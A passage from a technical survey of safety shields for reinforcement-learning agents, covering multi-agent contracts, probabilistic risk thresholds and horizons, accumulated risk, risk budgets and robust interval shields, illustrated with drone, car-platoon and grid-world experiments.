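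Early shields for teams also required all agents to observe the same information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis's *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024) addresses teams whose members observe different things. Their *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers cooperative agents that observe everything but have neither a model nor a safety specification.

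### Guarantees in a fixed order

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid computing a centralized shield. They order the agents, and each agent's shield relies only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order. The first agent's shield relies on no other agent's guarantees, so the reasoning is not circular.

One example is a line of ten cars. The front car drives by itself, and each of the other nine is controlled by an agent that observes its own car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Every second, the agent chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². The distance between neighbouring cars must always stay between 0 and 200 m, and cars that touch stop and no longer respond to their agents.

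If each shield is responsible only for the distance to the car ahead, only the last car in the line can have a shield. Any other car might be hit from behind, and once damaged it cannot keep its distance from the car ahead. Observing the car behind would not help, because the agent cannot stop that car from hitting it.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each shield assume that the car behind will not cause a crash, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The order runs from the back of the line to the front. This made shields possible for all nine agents, and because the agents have the same task, they could all use copies of a single shield:

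| Shield | Agents | Maximum distance | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 2 | 200 m | stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3% done |
| Centralized | 2 | 50 m | 78 minutes |
| Separate | 2 | 50 m | 3 seconds |
| Separate | 9 | 200 m | 6.5 seconds |

Brorholt and colleagues then trained the nine agents one at a time, ordered so that each agent's observations depended only on agents already trained. They scored the agents on the sum of all distances during a 100-second run, so closer driving was better. The shielded agents' total was 26,435, an average distance of about 29 m, and they had no safety violations in the evaluation.

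The best policy from MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training several agents, had no shield and reached a cost of 16,854, or about 19 m. Its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. Most MAPPO policies did much worse because of the penalties for unsafe states. The training methods also differed, so the 10 m difference can't be attributed to the shields' conservatism alone.

The second example is a chemical plant with ten production units that pass material to one another. No unit may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must not run empty. One of these two cannot guarantee on its own that it won't run empty, because its external provider delivers too little to meet the highest demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit not to run empty, so each unit could rely on the ones that supply it. This requirement restricts the other eight units more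 than the original specification did, but it made separate shields possible, and computing them took less than a second. Agents with these shields reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO agents.

In both examples, Brorholt and colleagues chose the guarantees by hand. They call finding such guarantees an art and leave automatic methods to future work.

### Contracts that contain circles

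Adalat and colleagues search for guarantees automatically and allow circular dependence. They call a list with one obligation for each agent a contract, and certify it in two steps:

1. Check that the obligations together imply the team's safety specification.
2. Compute the states from which the team can meet all the obligations forever. In each of these states, give every agent a set of permitted actions such that every combination leads back into the region.

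Soundness follows by induction on time, as with the drones. The theorem covers only safety specifications and treats all the obligations together, so the designer doesn't have to find an order for them. In operation, each agent must be able to work out its own permitted set from what it observes.

In one of the six tasks tested, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third agent, the runner, passes through to a goal. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back through any door it has entered. If the runner's shield treats the other two agents as hostile, it must assume that either might step off its plate at any time. The shield therefore keeps the runner away from the doors, and the runner never reaches the goal. The contract requires the other two to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the shield can let the runner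 through.

In three of the six tasks, including this one, no shields with hostile models could enforce the team's specification. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with such shields and came close to the results of a centrally controlled team. The teams had only two or three agents, and each result comes from three runs.

The search tries candidate contracts one after another. In a task with a line of cars, 22 of 12,001 candidates passed, and in a foraging task, 390 of 4,097 passed. During training, another algorithm switches between certified contracts from episode to episode and favours those that earn more reward. These may not be the contracts that permit the most actions, because a stricter contract can make it easier for the agents to learn to coordinate.

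### Where the guarantees stop

Every agent has to follow the same contract. In the example with 0 and 1, one safe contract requires agent 2 to choose 0 and leaves agent 1 free, and another does the reverse. If each agent follows the contract that leaves it free, both may choose 1, which is unsafe even though each shield works as designed. Adalat and colleagues prevent this by having all agents agree on a contract before each episode. Cars from different manufacturers may have no such agreement. A follower whose shield assumes the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² can hit a leader whose shield permits 10, even though neither shield has a fault.

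A failure in one agent can also remove the protection of others. The circular proof requires each agent to stay correct for only one step longer than the rest, so if a single sensor breaks, the whole team may no longer be required to stay correct. In the line of cars, a car whose shield fails may hit the car ahead, whose shield assumed this would never happen.

Unshielded machines and people make no guarantees. Bloem and colleagues advise being sceptical of assumptions about human operators. In their work on online shielding, Könighofer and colleagues treat the other agents as adversaries and consider all their possible movements. A designer can use contracts within the team and a hostile model for everyone else. Physical limits still apply to everyone. If no car's tyres allow braking above 10 m/s², a follower can keep 20 m behind a human driver instead of 40 m, as long as the driver doesn't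 crash. But another driver may cut into the middle of that gap and leave only 10 m.

People can also bring an agent's obligations into conflict. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road 22 m in front of the leader, whose shield limits braking to 8 m/s². The leader needs 25 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 7 m/s. At full braking it would stop after 20 m, but the follower, 15 m behind, would then hit the leader, also at about 7 m/s. The contract between the cars does not cover pedestrians, so the designers have to decide in advance whether the leader may break it in an emergency. If it may, the follower's shield can no longer rely on the braking limit, and the follower has to stay 20 m behind.

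## Do probabilities make shields less conservative, and at what price?

A game-based shield guards against every gust and manoeuvre in its model, including those that almost never happen. A probabilistic shield also uses the probability of each outcome, and blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold. It therefore permits many actions that a game-based shield would block, but the designer has to know the probabilities and accept that small risks can add up over a run.

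### Computing the risk of an action

Könighofer and colleagues define the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a horizon of *h* steps, starting with that action, if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold ε.

Let *x*(*s*, *h*) be the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state *s* within *h* steps. It is 1 if *s* is unsafe. If *s* is not unsafe, it is 0 for *h* = 0, and for longer horizons

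*x*(*s*, *h*) = min over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *x*(*s′*, *h* − 1).

Here *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. The sum over all next states *s′* is the risk of action *a*, and the minimum is the risk of the safest action. The computing time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

On the drone grid, the wind diverts the drone with probability 1 − *p*. If row B again serves as a safe end point, the two actions in cell 4A have these risks:

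- North: *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − *p*
- East: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1

The smallest achievable risk in 4A is therefore 1 − *p*, or 5 per cent if the wind diverts one flight in 20. In 3A, flying north is safe. Flying east leads to 4A with probability 0.95, where the drone faces a risk of at least 5 per cent, so the risk of flying east is at least 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75 per cent.

| Cell | Action | Risk within 1 step | Risk within 2 or more steps | ε = 0 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
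|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A | N | 0 | 0 | permits | permits | permits |
| 3A | E | 0 | 4.75% | blocks | blocks | permits |
| 4A | N | 5% | 5% | blocks | blocks | permits |
| 4A | E | 100% | 100% | blocks | blocks | blocks |

The last three columns use a horizon of at least two steps. With ε = 0, the shield makes the same decisions as the game-based shield. With a horizon of one step, it would permit flying east from 3A even at ε = 0, because the crash can happen only at the second step.

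At ε = 0.03, neither action in 4A is safe enough. The tool by Pranger and Könighofer then permits only the least risky action, flying north.

### Why the horizon is usually finite

Outside the winning region, the agent can never rule out a violation within some fixed number of steps. If it stays outside forever, it faces this chance repeatedly, and a violation eventually happens with probability 1. Over an unlimited horizon, the smallest achievable risk is therefore the smallest achievable probability of a violation before the agent reaches the winning region.

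The 50-second tank has an empty winning region, so its risk over an unlimited horizon is 1 in every state, and a shield with a risk threshold below 1 blocks every action.

Over one hour, the same tank is practically safe if its flows are as calm as in the earlier example. Suppose the tank starts half full and the valve is free to switch. The agent opens the valve at level 50 or below and closes it at level 51 or above, as soon as the holding rule allows. Each opening then carries a risk below the 1 in 10²³ given earlier. There are fewer than 40 openings an hour, so the total risk is less than 1 in 10²¹.

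Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing the horizon on the mission's length, the expected battery life or the time needed for a safety procedure. An unlimited horizon can still work if the agent is likely to reach a place where it is permanently safe, such as a goal that ends the run.

A short horizon has its own danger, because the agent may commit itself to a risk that lies beyond it. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect with a threshold of 5 per cent. In their crossroads task, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other pays more but carries a risk at every step. In their gravity task, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table shows the average reward of the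 final policy and the probability that an episode is unsafe:

| Horizon | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With horizons of up to 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road. In the gravity task, each extension of the horizon reduced both the danger and the reward. In three other tasks, the horizon affected safety much less.

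### Experiments with a second drone and with wind

Könighofer and colleagues tested a worst-case shield and several probabilistic shields in two drone experiments. They reported the results as averages over several training runs or as learned routes. In the first experiment, the agent had to deliver a package without hitting a building or a second drone, which the shield treated as an opponent trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never violated the safety specification and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward.

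In the second experiment, there was no other drone, but the wind displaced the agent with a probability of 5 per cent. The wind's direction varied from cell to cell. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used three different thresholds:

| Shield | Learned route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest path | Relatively high risk of hitting a building |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | Faster learning and higher reward than with no shield or with ε = 0 |
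| ε = 0 | Long detour around the building | Lower final reward |

Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training. The two shields that tolerated some risk kept the agent away from the most dangerous paths, so it had fewer routes to explore, but they left the passage between the buildings open.

The results differ because blocking unsafe actions reduced the agent's reward more in the second experiment. In the first, the agent could avoid the second drone and still earn about as much reward as an unshielded agent. In the second, the best route passed close to buildings, where the wind always left a small chance of a crash. A zero-risk shield had to block that route, however unlikely a crash was. The first experiment did not include a probabilistic shield, so it does not show that a worst-case shield is the better choice when another drone is nearby.

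Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar pair of experiments in MiniGridSafe, their collection of small grid worlds for testing shields. In the adversarial experiment, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught. It received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point if caught and 0.01 points per step. With a zero-risk shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. Without a shield, its reward stayed low and the number of captures kept rising.

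The shield's model was more hostile than the environment because it allowed the adversary to move in whatever way was worst for the agent, when the adversary actually followed a fixed patrol route. This extra caution did not stop the agent from reaching the goal, although a shield that modeled the patrol route might have permitted a faster path.

In the slippery experiment, the agent had to pass a lava field on tiles where it slipped north or south with probability 0.1. The shields used thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent over an unlimited horizon. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it slipped into the lava throughout training. The experiment did not include a zero-risk shield, so it does not show how much reward the agent gained because the shields tolerated some risk.

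### Earlier shields, and removing a shield after training

Jansen and colleagues introduced a probabilistic shield in 2018 and presented a later version in 2020. The shield permits an action if δ times the action's risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1, an action may be up to ten times as risky as the safest one.

A relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one action, even where every action is dangerous. But if the safest action has no risk, any δ above 0 makes the shield block every action that has some risk. In cell 3A, it would block flying east just as the game-based shield does. Jansen and colleagues also describe temporarily lowering δ to loosen the shield when the agent stops making progress.

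The probabilistic shields used models of how the other players usually behave, learned from observations in small arenas. In the smallest Pac-Man maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the share rose from 4 to 40 per cent. In a warehouse with several forklifts, the success rate was 16 per cent without a shield, 31 per cent when the shield covered the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71 per cent when it covered eight crossings.

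Another way to reduce the drawbacks of a conservative shield is to remove it after early training. Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), with agents that could not observe the exact state of their environment. Their shield tracks every state the agent might be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Like a game-based shield, it needs the list of possible transitions but not their probabilities.

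The agents trained for 5,000 episodes in six tasks. In two versions of the experiment, the shield was fully active for only the first 1,000 episodes. One version then switched it off at once. The other applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0, so the agent occasionally experienced the penalty for a forbidden action. The table shows the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the tasks:

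| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradually removing the shield preserved most of the safety and nearly all of the reward, but it gave up the safety guarantee. Carr and colleagues recommend removal when the shield is too conservative and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. In one of their tasks, the shield blocked moves that very rarely led to a collision, and it hardly improved the agent's reward.

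The agent has to keep learning while the shield is removed. In their work on online shielding, Könighofer and colleagues compared agents trained with and without shields in the computer game Snake. In most experiments, the policies learned with a shield were less safe when run without it than policies learned without one. This was true even for agents penalized for blocked actions. The results suggest that an agent trained with a shield will still need it after training.

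### When the probabilities are wrong

A probabilistic shield can permit actions that exceed its risk limit if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose a designer estimates that the wind diverts 2 per cent of flights, and sets ε to 0.03. The shield permits flying north from 4A, with a computed risk of 2 per cent. If the wind actually diverts 10 per cent of flights, the risk is 10 per cent, more than three times the limit. The game-based shield would block the action in both cases.

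Better measurements can correct an estimate of the wind, and some shields update their probabilities during operation. Jansen and colleagues give the buildup of errors over long horizons as another reason to look only a limited number of steps ahead.

### How small risks add up

Even with correct probabilities, the threshold limits the risk of each decision, not the risk of the whole run. Suppose ε is 0.03 and the agent always has a choice between a safe action and one with an immediate 3 per cent risk of a crash. The shield permits the risky action because the agent could act safely afterwards. At the next step, it permits the risky action again for the same reason. An agent that takes the risk at each of 20 steps crashes with probability

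1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46.

A horizon of 20 steps does not prevent this. The shield assumes at every step that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, but it never requires the agent to do so. In the wind experiment, the agent had a separate incentive to act safely, because it lost reward when it crashed.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows how a shield can take past risks into account. The agent chooses twice between a safe action and a shortcut with a 10 per cent risk of failure, then takes a final step with an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. The total risk is 10 per cent without shortcuts, 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent with one, and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent with both. If the operator's limit is 20 per cent, the agent may take one shortcut but not two.

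A shield that checks each decision separately permits both shortcuts. At the first choice, taking the shortcut and then behaving safely has a risk of 19 per cent. At the second choice, the agent has already survived the first shortcut, so the computed risk is again 19 per cent.

To respect the limit, a shield has to remember the first choice or rule out one of the shortcuts in advance. Permissive policies take this approach, giving the agent a set of actions that keeps the total risk within the limit whatever it picks. Könighofer and colleagues point out that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and may block an action because of an earlier risk even if that risk did no harm. They therefore prefer to check each decision separately, though they acknowledge that the agent may then exceed the limit.

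### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A safety game has a single best shield. Heck and colleagues prove that this no longer holds when some risk is acceptable.

The proof uses a model in which the agent moves left or right at random, with equal probability. On either side, it can then choose a safe action or one that certainly fails. The limit on the risk of failure is 50 per cent. A policy that fails only on the left meets this limit, as does one that fails only on the right, but a policy that fails on both sides has a risk of 100 per cent.

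If the shield permits the failing action on both sides, it also permits the policy that always fails. If it blocks the action on one side, it interferes with a policy whose total risk was acceptable. No shield can avoid both problems, because it observes only the side the agent is on and not what the agent would have done on the other.

Heck and colleagues therefore define two shields that make opposite assumptions about the situations they do not observe. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there, and the pessimistic shield assumes that it would have acted as dangerously as possible. Applying their definitions to the two examples gives these results:

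| | Each decision separately | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shortcut | permits | permits | blocks |
| Second shortcut after taking the first | permits | blocks | – |
| Second shortcut after a safe first choice | permits | permits | permits |
| Highest total risk with shortcuts (limit 20%) | 27.1% | 19% | 19% |
| Failing action on the left or right | blocks | permits | blocks |
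| Highest total risk with two sides (limit 50%) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The optimistic shield permits every policy that meets the limit, but also some that do not. The pessimistic shield always keeps the total risk within the limit. But because it assumes the worst about the agent, in the experiments of Heck and colleagues it was as conservative as the classical zero-risk shield, which assumes the worst about the environment, and permitted the same actions.

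Heck and colleagues describe saturated shields, which lie between these two. A saturated shield meets the limit, but permitting any further policy would exceed it. In the model with two sides, one saturated shield permits the failing action only on the left, and another permits it only on the right. The designer has to choose between them, much as they would between competing environment assumptions.

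Heck and colleagues build towards a saturated shield from records of what the agent tried to do. They start with a pessimistic shield, which permits only the safest actions, then add each recorded choice if the total risk stays within the limit. The order matters, because an unimportant choice added early can use up allowed risk that a more useful choice would need. The shield may change only between episodes, since a change during an episode could let the agent exceed the limit. In their experiments, the resulting shields were safe and permitted much more than the pessimistic one, but building them could require large records.

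### Dividing a risk budget

A simpler way to limit the total risk is to divide the limit among the decisions. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield with a safe backup policy and a separate limit for each step. The shield allows the agent's action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is within that step's limit. The paper proves that the total risk is at most ε if the step limits add up to at most ε and the risk of following the backup policy from the start is at most ε.

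To keep the total risk to 3 per cent over 20 decisions, the designer could allow 0.15 per cent per decision. The shield would then block flying east from 3A and flying north from 4A, where the risks are close to 5 per cent. For a run of unlimited length, the designer could start with a limit of 1.5 per cent and halve it at each decision. By the tenth decision, the limit would be about 0.003 per cent, so the shield would soon be almost as strict as one that allows no risk.

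Fixed limits also waste any risk allowance the agent does not use. *ProSh* (2025) adds the remaining risk budget to the state that the agent and the shield observe, so the agent can save it for a decision where the risk is worth more. The method does not require a model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned backup critic estimates risk. The theoretical results also focus on environments without randomness.

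The risk allowed per step can be very small in long tasks. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a Pac-Man task with a safety bound of 1 per cent and episodes of 1,000 steps. Spread evenly over an episode, that bound would allow a risk of 0.001 per cent per step.

### Chance for the wind, an opponent for the pilot

The stochastic games mentioned earlier model some events as random and others as an opponent's choices. To compute the risk, the algorithm averages over the random events and assumes that the agent makes the safest choice and each opponent makes the most dangerous one.

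Suppose the wind has a 5 per cent chance of pushing the agent into a cell that a second drone can also enter. According to past flights, the second drone enters that cell 10 per cent of the time, independently of the wind. The computed risk of a collision depends on the model:

| Model | Wind | Second drone | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety game | opponent | opponent | treated as certain |
| Stochastic game | 5% | opponent | 5% |
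| MDP | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 5 per cent, the stochastic game permits the action and the safety game blocks it. If the other pilot were hostile, the risk computed from the MDP would be ten times too low. The stochastic game's figure would still be an upper limit on the risk, because the only probability it relies on is the wind's.

Pranger and Könighofer extended their tool with algorithms for these games that guarantee correct risk values for the model. The tool still has to list every state, which restricts it to small models.

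### When the designer knows only a range

Interval models are uncertain MDPs that give each transition a lower and an upper limit on its probability. A robust shield assumes the worst probabilities within these limits. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent, where the threshold is 20 per cent. A robust shield blocks the action because the risk might be 30 per cent. An optimistic interval shield, which assumes the best probabilities within the limits, permits it.

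More data narrow the intervals, so a robust shield usually becomes less conservative as the agent gains experience. But the agent gains no experience with actions that the shield always blocks. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a random action in 5 per cent of training steps, even if the shield would block it. This helps the shield improve, but the shield then does not control every action during training.

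Their gravity task shows what uncertainty about the probabilities can cost. All the shields in the table had a horizon of 100 steps and a threshold of 5 per cent, and the results are averages over 100 training runs:

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities known | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Robust, learned intervals without a statistical guarantee | 8.27 | 4.0% |
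| Robust, learned intervals with 90% confidence | −2.56 | 0.0% |

The shield built from learned probability intervals was about as safe as the one built from the true probabilities, but its agent earned less than half as much reward. Requiring the intervals to contain all the true probabilities with 90 per cent confidence made them wider. The resulting shield prevented nearly all unsafe episodes, but the agent lost more reward than it earned.

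A robust shield does not always produce a safer agent. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the agents found an imperfect route early and gathered most of their data on it. The intervals for other routes stayed wide, which made those routes look more dangerous, so the shield kept the agents on the familiar route even though a safer one might have existed.
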